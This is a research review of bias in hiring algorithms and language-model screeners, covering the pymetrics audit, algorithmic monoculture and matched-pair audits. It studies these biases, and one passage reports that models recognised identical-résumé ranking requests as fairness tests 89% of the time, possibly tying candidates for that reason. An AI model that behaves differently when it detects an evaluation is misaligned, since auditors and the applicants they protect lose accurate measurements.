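One objection is that the models did nothing wrong by the standard they were given, because when every group has a 90% chance of success, a player loses nothing by sticking with one that has already succeeded. Lowering the odds to 10% reduced segregation, though unevenly. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 when it wrote out its reasoning and 1.23 when it didn't. In another version, each group was best at one class of job, with success rates from 75% to 90%. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Doubling the number of rounds to 80 made no significant difference. The 26.3% result is only weak evidence of poor exploration, because 40 rounds allow an average of 2.5 tries for each pairing of group and job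 class, and even a player who explored perfectly could not reliably tell 75% from 90% with so few.

Several obvious remedies had little effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not significantly improve results in three of the four models tested. Written reasoning usually helped slightly, and appeals to fairness helped in some cases. More information about the applicants helped more. In a version about resettling refugees, adding age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42.

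The most effective change was a bonus for variety. On top of the point for a successful hire, the player earned 1/(1 + m) points, where m is the number of people from that group already hired for that class of job. The first such hire earned an extra point and the second earned half a point. Almost every model then scored below the random baseline, though Gemini still segregated the groups. The bonus rewards an even spread whether or not the groups differ, so it reduced the number of successful hires in a test where each group actually suited a different class of job.

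*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (Guo and Xu, 2026) reports a related effect among language-model agents that worked together. The agents had numbers instead of names, and each had an 80% chance of success at every task. They saw each other's results, exchanged messages and then judged who suited which job. Within a single run, the agents firmly associated particular colleagues with particular jobs, though their judgements showed almost no pattern when averaged over all runs.

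The role stereotyping index multiplies the top job category's share of the total score by the natural logarithm of the number of categories. It averaged about 0.7 when tasks were assigned at random and 0.9 when an AI boss assigned them based on past performance. With four categories, that is a rise in the top category's share from about 51% to 65%. The boss took over only after a phase of random assignment, so longer histories may account for part of the rise.

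### Giving uncertain candidates a bonus

An employer can also give more weight to exploration when it would learn more from it. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built a résumé screener that does this and compared it with an ordinary one. They used 88,666 applications submitted to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their applications, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

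The ordinary, supervised model ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model adds a bonus for applicants who are unlike the people in its training data:

$$\text{score} = \hat{E}[Y \mid X] + \alpha\sqrt{(X-\bar{X})'\,V^{-1}\,(X-\bar{X})}$$

The first term is the predicted chance of a hire. X lists the applicant's features, X̄ is their average, and V measures how much the features vary in the training data and grows as examples accumulate. The study sets α to 1.96, so the score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval.

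Suppose there is only one feature, and 5% of 1,000 past interviewees have it. The bonus, including α, is 0.27 for an applicant with the feature and 0.01 for one without it. An applicant with the feature and a predicted chance of 10% scores 0.37, ahead of an applicant without it whose predicted chance is 30%, who scores 0.31. With four times as many examples in the same proportions, the bonuses would halve, and the applicant with the feature would score about 0.24 and fall behind.

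Li and colleagues trained both models on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then had them select from later applicants. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added the results of the newly selected people to the training data and retrained the models. Each model selected as many people for interview as the recruiters had.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
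| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share hired if interviewed (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Even with retraining, the supervised model selected few Black or Hispanic applicants, although they made up 13% of the pool. The exploring model's choices had somewhat lower estimated quality than the supervised model's, but far higher estimated quality than the recruiters'.

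The exploring model did not treat all groups equally, however. A group's relative selection rate is its share of those selected divided by its share of applicants, and the impact ratio is one group's rate divided by another's. For Black and Hispanic applicants together, the impact ratio relative to White applicants was about 0.60 under the recruiters and 0.22 under the supervised model. Under the exploring model, Asian applicants had the lowest selection rate, with an impact ratio of about 0.40 relative to Black and Hispanic applicants. Most applicants were Asian, so being Asian earned little exploration bonus. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs, the Asian share of its selections rose from 43% to 63% and the Black or Hispanic share fell to 14%.

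Because of selective labels, the hiring rates for the two models are estimates. The researchers approached the problem in three ways:

- **Interviewed applicants only.** Among people with known results, high scores from either model went with a higher chance of a hire. A score that imitated the recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to it, or a slightly negative one.
- **Reweighting.** Giving extra weight to interviewed people who resembled the models' choices produced the 32% and 27% in the table. The assumption that recruiters knew nothing useful beyond the recorded data is fairly plausible here, because they worked from standardised online applications and never met the applicants.
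- **Lenient and strict screeners.** The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, so some people got an interview only because their screener was lenient. Among these borderline candidates, the company hired 8.5% of those with high exploring scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. High scorers were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

The third method relies least on the assumption about recruiters' knowledge, but it covers only borderline candidates and gives a much smaller advantage. All three measure quality by the company's own hiring decisions, so a bias among its interviewers would also bias the results. Job-performance ratings were available for too few people to resolve this.

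The study is also weaker evidence about learning than about selection. The researchers worked from old records, so they could add a new result only if the recruiters had interviewed the person the model selected. They saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months. To study learning, they simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants until all of them would have been hired. The exploring model detected the change sooner than the supervised model, which rarely selected Black applicants and so learned slowly. In simulations where a minority group's quality fell, the exploring model sharply cut how many of its members it selected.

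### Passing a bias on through memory

Some AI agents store past work and retrieve it for later tasks, which gives a bias another way to spread. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested whether an evaluator's preference could reach an agent that the evaluator had never scored. One agent wrote four answers to each question, and an evaluator that favoured longer answers chose one to store. A second agent retrieved stored answers while working on new questions. Liu compared its behaviour with that of an agent whose stored answers had been chosen by an unbiased evaluator.

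With DeepSeek-Chat, an older model, the preference for length carried over. The distance between the two agents' score distributions was 13.18 (95% interval 9.05 to 21.10). It fell to 2.03 when a language model merged and summarised the memories, probably because summaries shorten long answers. Some effect appeared even when only 20% of the memories came from the biased evaluator. The size of these figures is hard to interpret, because the paper defines evaluator scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average lengths of the stored answers differed by only eight words (298 compared with 290).

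The effect did not appear in two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu tested Sonnet only once. A preference for phrases that signal authority, such as "studies show", did not spread in any of the 15 controlled runs, although an earlier exploratory run had suggested that it might. The evaluators were artificial, and the comparison between models used only 12 tasks to build the memory and six to test it. So far, the evidence that agents pass on an evaluator's bias through memory is limited to one kind of bias in one older model.

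## What has a widely used hiring algorithm done to its applicants?

The fullest record of a hiring algorithm in use comes from pymetrics, a vendor whose models scored applicants on how they played online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its recommendations on 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The recommendations passed the four-fifths rule across all positions combined. But when the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten positions and on Asian applicants in about one in twenty. People who applied to several positions were also turned down for all of them more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent.

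Applicants played 12 or 16 games, 12 of which were the same for every position. Pymetrics normally used a cutoff of 0.5, although some clients divided the scores into finer bands. On average, 41.8% of applications got no recommendation, which the researchers count as a rejection. They don't know what employers did next, but positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at many that the model didn't recommend. The data agreement let pymetrics remove confidential company information from the paper but not veto the findings.

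### The gap that pooling hid

With all positions pooled, Black applicants had an impact ratio of 0.90, and Asian and Hispanic applicants had higher ones. The company's own researchers had published similar results. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers who ran the study, explains with a warehouse job and a finance job how such an average can mislead. With invented numbers, the example looks like this:

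| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 160 of 200 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.63 (White) |
| Finance job | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.50 (Black) |
| Both jobs pooled | 220 of 400 (55%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, in opposite directions, and the pooled figures are identical.

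Pooling applicants across jobs can hide a gap even if both jobs disadvantage the same group. Suppose the model for one job recommends 80% of White and 60% of Black applicants, and a stricter model for a second job recommends 40% and 30%. The impact ratio is 0.75 for each job. If 300 of 400 Black applicants apply for the first job and 300 of 400 White applicants apply for the second, with the rest of each group applying for the other job, the pooled rates are 52.5% for Black applicants and 50% for White applicants.

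US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and excluded those where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
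| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

When several hundred positions are tested, some will pass the significance threshold by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It uses each position's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal. The method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first k, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/m. On average, no more than about 5% of the gaps it keeps should be due to chance.

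The test still makes false alarms more likely because it compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and the highest of several uncertain rates tends to be an overestimate. This would affect Hispanic applicants too, but only six positions had an adverse impact on them, even though the data included nearly as many Hispanic applicants as Black applicants. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 82 positions.

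In the interview with Smith, Bana described a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, and called this "roughly the pattern we found". The table gives only limited support for this. If many positions had strongly favoured Black or Asian applicants, more than four positions would have had an adverse impact on White applicants. Dilution seems a better explanation for most of the effect, with wide gaps in a minority of positions hidden by averaging them with small gaps in many others.

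The gaps varied by type of work. After correction, 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 in sales. By gender alone, 17 positions had an adverse impact on women and one on men. In the positions with adverse impact, pymetrics would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants if both groups had matched the rate of the most-recommended group. The Asian figure is larger because Asian applicants submitted about five times as many applications as Black applicants.

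These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics had confirmed these efforts for the seven models they inspected. A model can pass such a check and still fail in use if later applicants play the assessment's games differently from the people in the test data, though the study can't show whether this happened. According to pymetrics's *Understanding Your Assessment*, the firm BABL AI also audits the assessment every year under New York City's law. But the city's guidance seems to allow a vendor to merge data from many employers, which can hide gaps in single positions.

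The study has several gaps. About 60% of applicants gave no race. The researchers expect they undercounted the harm, since many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. But the percentages could be too high or too low if people who disclose their race differ from those who don't. Only about 35% of the applicants who gave a country named the United States, so for many of these jobs the four-fifths rule is only a benchmark. The researchers also had no data on job performance, so they can't say whether a group's lower rate came from errors in the scores or from a difference that mattered for the work.

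Stanford HAI's summary states that the tools "increase racial bias", which goes further than the paper. The study did not compare pymetrics with what the same employers would otherwise have used, and Bana told Smith that the study contains no causal evidence. The summary also states that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with an adverse impact on them. The correct figure is 30.7%, because 26% is the share of applications.

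### Rejection from every position

Systemic rejection means that a person fails at every position they applied to. Some of it would happen by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues compared the observed rate with a baseline of independent decisions. If position j recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the baseline probability that someone who applies to k positions gets no recommendation is

$$P(\text{rejected by all}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k}(1 - s_j)$$

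The researchers averaged this probability over the applicants, based on the positions each had applied to. As a rough guide, if every position rejected half its applicants and the decisions were independent, about 6% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would 0.1% of those who applied to ten. The observed rates were 10% and 4%.

The 4% figure for ten positions represents about 21 people, because some 84% of applicants applied only once and 522 applied to exactly ten positions. The figure for four positions is much more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people, roughly 3,600 of whom got no recommendation. The observed rate was also above the baseline at every number of applications examined.

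Some of the excess arose because 42 models served positions at more than one company, so anyone who applied to two positions with the same model got the same score twice. But few applicants did this, so most of the excess probably came from different models scoring the same evidence. pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. Playing badly one day is random error, but reusing the results makes it act like a bias against that person, because applying elsewhere no longer averages it out.

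Applicants' own behaviour could also raise the rate of systemic rejection, even if every decision were independent. People who find a job stop applying, so those who have applied many times will include a disproportionate number whom earlier models rejected.

A simulation avoids that problem. The models always give the same assessment results the same score, so the researchers could find out what would have happened if people had applied everywhere. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through 495 models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Each of them got at least 52 recommendations, so all of them could have got past this stage somewhere.

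Nobody applies to every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic set of applications. For each person, they listed the models that had assessed at least one other applicant to the same positions, an average of 145 models, and drew from that list at random. Applicants needed 25 draws before their chance of failing with every model fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. Passing would only have put them in the pool that a recruiter looks at.

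Some of the excess over the baseline reflects differences in applicants' ability, because accurate employers would turn down many of the same people even if they never shared a vendor. To find out how independent ordinary hiring is, Bommasani and colleagues used data from an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. They treated applications with the same name and personal traits as coming from one person. If employers had decided independently, 33.3% of those with four applications would have heard from no one, and the observed share was 28.9%. For those with ten applications, the expected share was 6.4% and the observed share was 3.2%. Overall, the data fitted the baseline well.

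The researchers infer that the excess may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening. The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion, because the economists had designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing to employers. When applicants don't differ in ability, employers have little reason to favour the same ones, so their decisions should look independent. Real applicants to those 108 firms would probably have had correlated results too, but nobody has measured how strongly.

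### Is a shared algorithm worse than separate ones?

pymetrics is one of several vendors with many large clients. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from another, HireVue. Economists and computer scientists disagree about how much harm such algorithmic monoculture does.

The original theoretical argument concerns the quality of the people hired. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms.

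Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the vendor's does so 60% of the time. (Both follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant, here 0.50 for the firms and 0.46 for the vendor.) The average worth of the person a firm hires is then:

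| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the vendor's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the vendor's ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the vendor whatever its rival does, so both use it. Each then gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 it would have had if the vendor did not exist. When the firms share a ranking, the one that hires second has to take the runner-up from the same list, which contains the same mistakes. A separate ranking would have given it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

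The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and it disappears if the vendor's ranking puts the best candidate first 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate shared ranking leaves both firms worse off. The proof doesn't show how often real vendors' rankings fall in that range of accuracy. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better by choosing strategically than by simply following the shared ranking.

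Applicants have a different worry, that a shared algorithm will shut some of them out of work altogether. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this objection fails. If 90 firms have one job each and 100 people want them, ten people end up without a job however the firms rank them. When the firms share a ranking, someone who narrowly misses out at one firm is at the top of the list for the next. A shared algorithm also isn't always more likely than a mixture of algorithms to exclude a whole racial or age group. If every available algorithm put some group at the very bottom, a shared one would certainly exclude a group, while a mixture might not. But if none of them did, a shared algorithm would never exclude a whole group, while a mixture still could by chance.

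Hedden and Raghavan's argument is about who gets jobs, whereas the pymetrics data are about who gets a recruiter's attention. They reply that reaching a recruiter is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. That seems right for a single vacancy, but it leaves open who gets the jobs. They also reject the complaint that a shared algorithm stops people from improving their chances, partly because the complaint assumes that the algorithm looks only at features applicants can't change. Pymetrics stored applicants' game results for 330 days at a time, so during that period the results were close to being such a feature.

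They give more weight to the objection that separate algorithms pool more information. They cite a model by Peng and Garg in which many firms each use an independent, equally accurate algorithm. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1, because a good candidate whom one algorithm underrates can still be hired by another firm. This benefit depends on the algorithms making different mistakes. A single algorithm that averaged all the others could do at least as well, but firms may not be able to build one. Separate algorithms also make discrimination harder to trace, since no single ranking explains who was hired.

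### Language models that make the same mistakes

The pymetrics data end in 2022, before language models became common screening tools. Employers can now choose among many such models from competing companies, but this could still produce a monoculture if the models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. On a set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even if they came from different companies.

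In the same study, 20 language models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In a simulation, 20 firms with the same vacancy each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently and 75% if they had all used the same model.

An employer would want some of that agreement, since some of the résumés suited the job better. To isolate the models' errors, Kim and colleagues subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings. For two typical models from different companies, the remainders still had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how far the models share errors, because any mistake in a human rating enters both remainders.

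Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, examined whether the shared errors fall on particular groups. They tested two versions of each of ten open models from ten developers. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the post-trained version was trained further to follow instructions. In each of 760 invented contests across 76 occupations, the model saw a vacancy and two short profiles and chose whom to interview. The researchers wrote eight versions of one profile, varying the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman and the graduation year to suggest an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. Each model judged every version of that profile 20 times.

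A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of this rise is not evidence of bias, because the rate also goes up when models agree more about who is the better candidate. Ten models that each favoured one profile at random would exclude about 1% of candidates, while ten that always agreed would exclude about half, since one of the two profiles has to lose. After post-training, the models agreed more because their choices depended more on how well titles, degrees and skills matched the vacancy.

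The differences between groups are better evidence of bias, because every group had the same qualifications. Among the post-trained models, exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight groups, compared with 2.9% to 8.3% for the base models. Age accounted for most of the spread, with average exclusion of 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. All ten post-trained models were less likely to choose an older candidate, by 1 to 13 percentage points, so older candidates were at a disadvantage whichever of these models was used.

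Bone and colleagues also measured how much the models agreed with each other, both in their biases and about qualifications. For biases, they compared how the models' preferences shifted when only the name or graduation year changed. For qualifications, they averaged over the eight versions of each profile and compared which profiles the models preferred. Post-training raised the average correlation between models by 0.09 for biases and 0.38 for qualifications. The two effects compound, because a small penalty for age does more harm when a candidate who narrowly loses with one model tends to lose with the others as well.

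The age penalty may come from a particular stage of training. For the Olmo model, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, the penalty grew from 5 to 10 percentage points during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. It barely changed in later stages. The same stage also brought the largest improvement in matching candidates to vacancies. This is one model, so other developers' training may work differently.

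The experiment used sparse profiles with a job title, a degree, a school and a few skills, and models small enough to run on a single chip. A graduation year also shows how long someone took to reach their current title, so part of the penalty may reflect a judgement about career progress. The exclusion rates depend heavily on the task. When the post-trained models rated applicants one at a time from 1 to 10, 47% to 55% of each group counted as excluded, and older applicants again did worse.

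## Which job applicants do language models favour?

Audits differ on which applicants language models favour. In 2024, three models that match résumés to job descriptions mostly favoured White names. Most chat models tested since then have shown either no racial gap or a small one in favour of Black applicants. A salary experiment in November 2026 found a preference for men. There is more consistent evidence that evaluators score application letters from small models that run on a laptop lower than letters from large commercial models.

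### How to audit a model with matched pairs

Matched-pair tests of résumés usually vary the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) invented four candidates for each of about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States. They made two versions of each candidate, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name, and kept education, work history, age and gender the same. Each prompt contained one version and told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero to limit random variation.

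Only pairs that get different answers affect the result. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named version passes, c the number in which only the Black-named version passes, and N the number of all pairs, the gap is (b − c)/N. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953, c was 443 and N was 24,024, so the gap was 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. The test statistic was about 186. By chance alone, it would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty.

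Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by an average of 3.0 percentage points, but the name changed its decision on whether to interview an invented candidate in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences went in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and an interview transcript. The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had language models rate them from 1 to 5. Names are imperfect signals of race and gender, because they also suggest social class and how foreign someone is. The researchers therefore asked the models to guess each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the guesses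 matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

Testing an application with no name can reveal effects that a comparison between groups would miss. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. A Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name.

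The wording of a job advert can matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job-seekers and rate their interest in a post. When the advert used coded exclusionary language, ratings were lowest for Black personas, at about 6.8 out of 10, and gender made almost no difference.

Researchers must also choose between scoring candidates one at a time and comparing them side by side. A comparison can reveal preferences too small to change a five-point rating. But it also makes the purpose of the test more obvious, and the order of the candidates can affect the result. If the model must choose between otherwise identical résumés, even a tiny preference can determine every choice.

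### The conflicting results

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The researchers added names to 554 résumés and used the models to select the 10% most similar to each of 571 job descriptions. Men's names had a statistically significant advantage in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's names in every test. These percentages do not show how large the gaps were, and with more than three million comparisons between résumés and job descriptions, even a small gap could be statistically significant.

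Gaebler and colleagues found that eight chat models gave slightly higher ratings to women and racial minorities. A later version of the study tested 11 models and found the same pattern, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine.

Three other studies cover newer models or different tasks. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score invented freelancers for software projects in France. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five older models to estimate candidates' salaries.

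| Study | Models | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions | White names favoured in 85.1% of tests, Black names in 8.6% |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 chat models, later 11 | 801 applications, 8 versions of each | Women and minorities generally rated higher, by up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 chat models | 24,024 pairs per model | From 2.1 points in favour of White names to 3.0 in favour of Black names |
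| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 chat models | 12 hiring profiles, 40 names | Black names rated 0.047 points higher out of 5, not significant after correction |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1 chat model | 172,800 pairings of profile and project | Women's names 0.002 points higher out of 10, Arabic names 0.001, neither significant |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 chat models | 2,484 résumés, 12 versions of each | Men's estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher |

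In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favour White names significantly. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and seven of those results remained significant after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

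Vohra and Ravikiran measured a rating gap of about 0.04 standard deviations in hiring. With a bar two standard deviations above the favoured group's mean, that gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.91. In the earlier example of a strict bar, a gap of 0.2 gave a ratio of 0.61.

A vendor's study reports much wider racial gaps, but it does not measure the effect of names, because software had removed them and the candidates had different qualifications. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared nine language models with a product from their employer, Eightfold, on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs. The language models' lowest racial impact ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, while the product's was 0.96. A low ratio does not necessarily mean that a model favoured White applicants. GPT-4o, for example,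 passed 76.6% of Asian, 68.5% of White, 65.9% of Black and 59.3% of Native American candidates.

### Why the audits disagree

None of these audits ran both embedding models and chat models on the same résumés and names, so they can't show whether the type of model explains the disagreement. Wilson and Caliskan isolated the effect of how common a name is. Their main set of White names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black names, roughly in proportion to the US population. When they used equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

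Much of the original result may therefore reflect a preference for familiar names. Such a preference could still harm applicants, because the names in the main set are closer to what an employer would see.

**Rating and ranking.** In an earlier study of charitable aid, models gave minority applicants higher ratings one at a time but ranked some of them lower side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage. They kept the profiles, names and models the same, changed only whether they asked for ratings or a ranking, and found no reversal. In hiring, a larger follow-up ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places in a list of four. The largest penalty in the charity study was 0.067.

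This comparison isolates the effect of the format only for rankings that allow ties. When all four candidates had identical résumés, the models tied them every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The ties could therefore come from the identical text or from the models recognising the test.

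The researchers mixed résumés of different quality to get a usable ranking, and the models then described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. Being listed first raised a résumé's rank by 0.11 places. In standard deviations, this was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the difference between the two could be due to chance.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a forced choice. Hoffmann and colleagues found in a preliminary test that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more weight to demographic details when it ranked freelancers than when it scored them. In the earlier study by Bone and colleagues, older applicants did worse in both formats, so at least that disadvantage doesn't depend on forcing a choice.

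Hoffmann and colleagues also show how an average can hide differences in treatment. A perfectly matched freelancer with an Arabic name scored 0.026 points below one with a European name. But the penalty for inexperience was 0.071 points smaller for Arabic names, so an inexperienced freelancer with an Arabic name scored 0.045 points above one with a European name. An employer that interviews only the strongest candidates would see the penalty for Arabic names but not the offsetting advantage.

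Gaebler and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in several contexts. The advantage for women and minorities remained when they removed the interviews, reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines or moved the job to a mostly White school district in West Virginia. Lack of detail therefore doesn't explain why the model favoured women and minorities.

According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic detail. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, whose interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher.

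*What's in a Name?* (Salinas de León, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) found that Black women's names received the worst outcomes across 42 prompt templates. Adding a relevant number to the prompt could counteract the bias, but descriptive details had inconsistent effects and sometimes made it worse.

**Post-training.** In the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for bias after the initial training. The results from Gao and colleagues fit this idea, but their study includes only one model from before 2024, and the later models also differ from it in size, training data and developer.

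A model's age alone can't account for the direction of its bias. GPT-3.5 favoured White and male names in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but women and minorities in the one by Gaebler and colleagues. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and they used different jobs, applications and questions.

To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it. Bone and colleagues did this, but their clearest result was a disadvantage for older applicants. It is still unknown whether post-training explains the change in racial and gender bias.

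Language models may respond differently to a name, a pronoun and a club membership, even when all three suggest that a person belongs to the same group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts, in which the choice of cue could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

In the salary study by Keita and colleagues, the male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in wording as well as names. Men's versions used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while women's used "empathetic" and "people manager". The higher salaries for men are therefore evidence of the combined effect of names and wording.

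To separate the effects of names and descriptions, the researchers swapped them on 300 résumés and tested four of the models. When the prompt described an ordinary recruiter and the description was held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models and had no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt described a senior expert with fairness training, they had a significant effect only in Llama, raising the estimate by 2.0%. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate by 1.0% to 2.9% across all eight combinations of model and recruiter.

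The salary gap doesn't directly contradict the audits in which women received higher ratings. A model could rate a woman above a man and still predict lower pay for her, because women are often paid less than men for comparable work. An employer that uses models both to rate applicants and to set salaries could help a woman get an interview and then offer her too little.

### Do models prefer applications written by other models?

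Earlier research found that language models often prefer machine-written text, especially their own. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found models chose résumés they had written over human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. Xu and colleagues also estimated that using the same model as the employer raised an applicant's chance of reaching the shortlist by 23% to 60%.

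That comparison can't fully separate a model's preference for its own writing from a preference for machine writing in general. Xu and colleagues ran only a limited test with another writer model, and the results varied. Other work links self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own text. Saraf and colleagues found that naming a model as the author also changed preferences by up to 50%, even when the label was false.

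Pagan and colleagues compared cover letters written by 11 language models. For each of ten jobs, they chose 50 real CVs, half of which matched the job more closely than the rest. Each model wrote a letter for every candidate and was told not to invent credentials. All the letters used the same gender-neutral name. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10 based on the CV alone, the letter alone or both.

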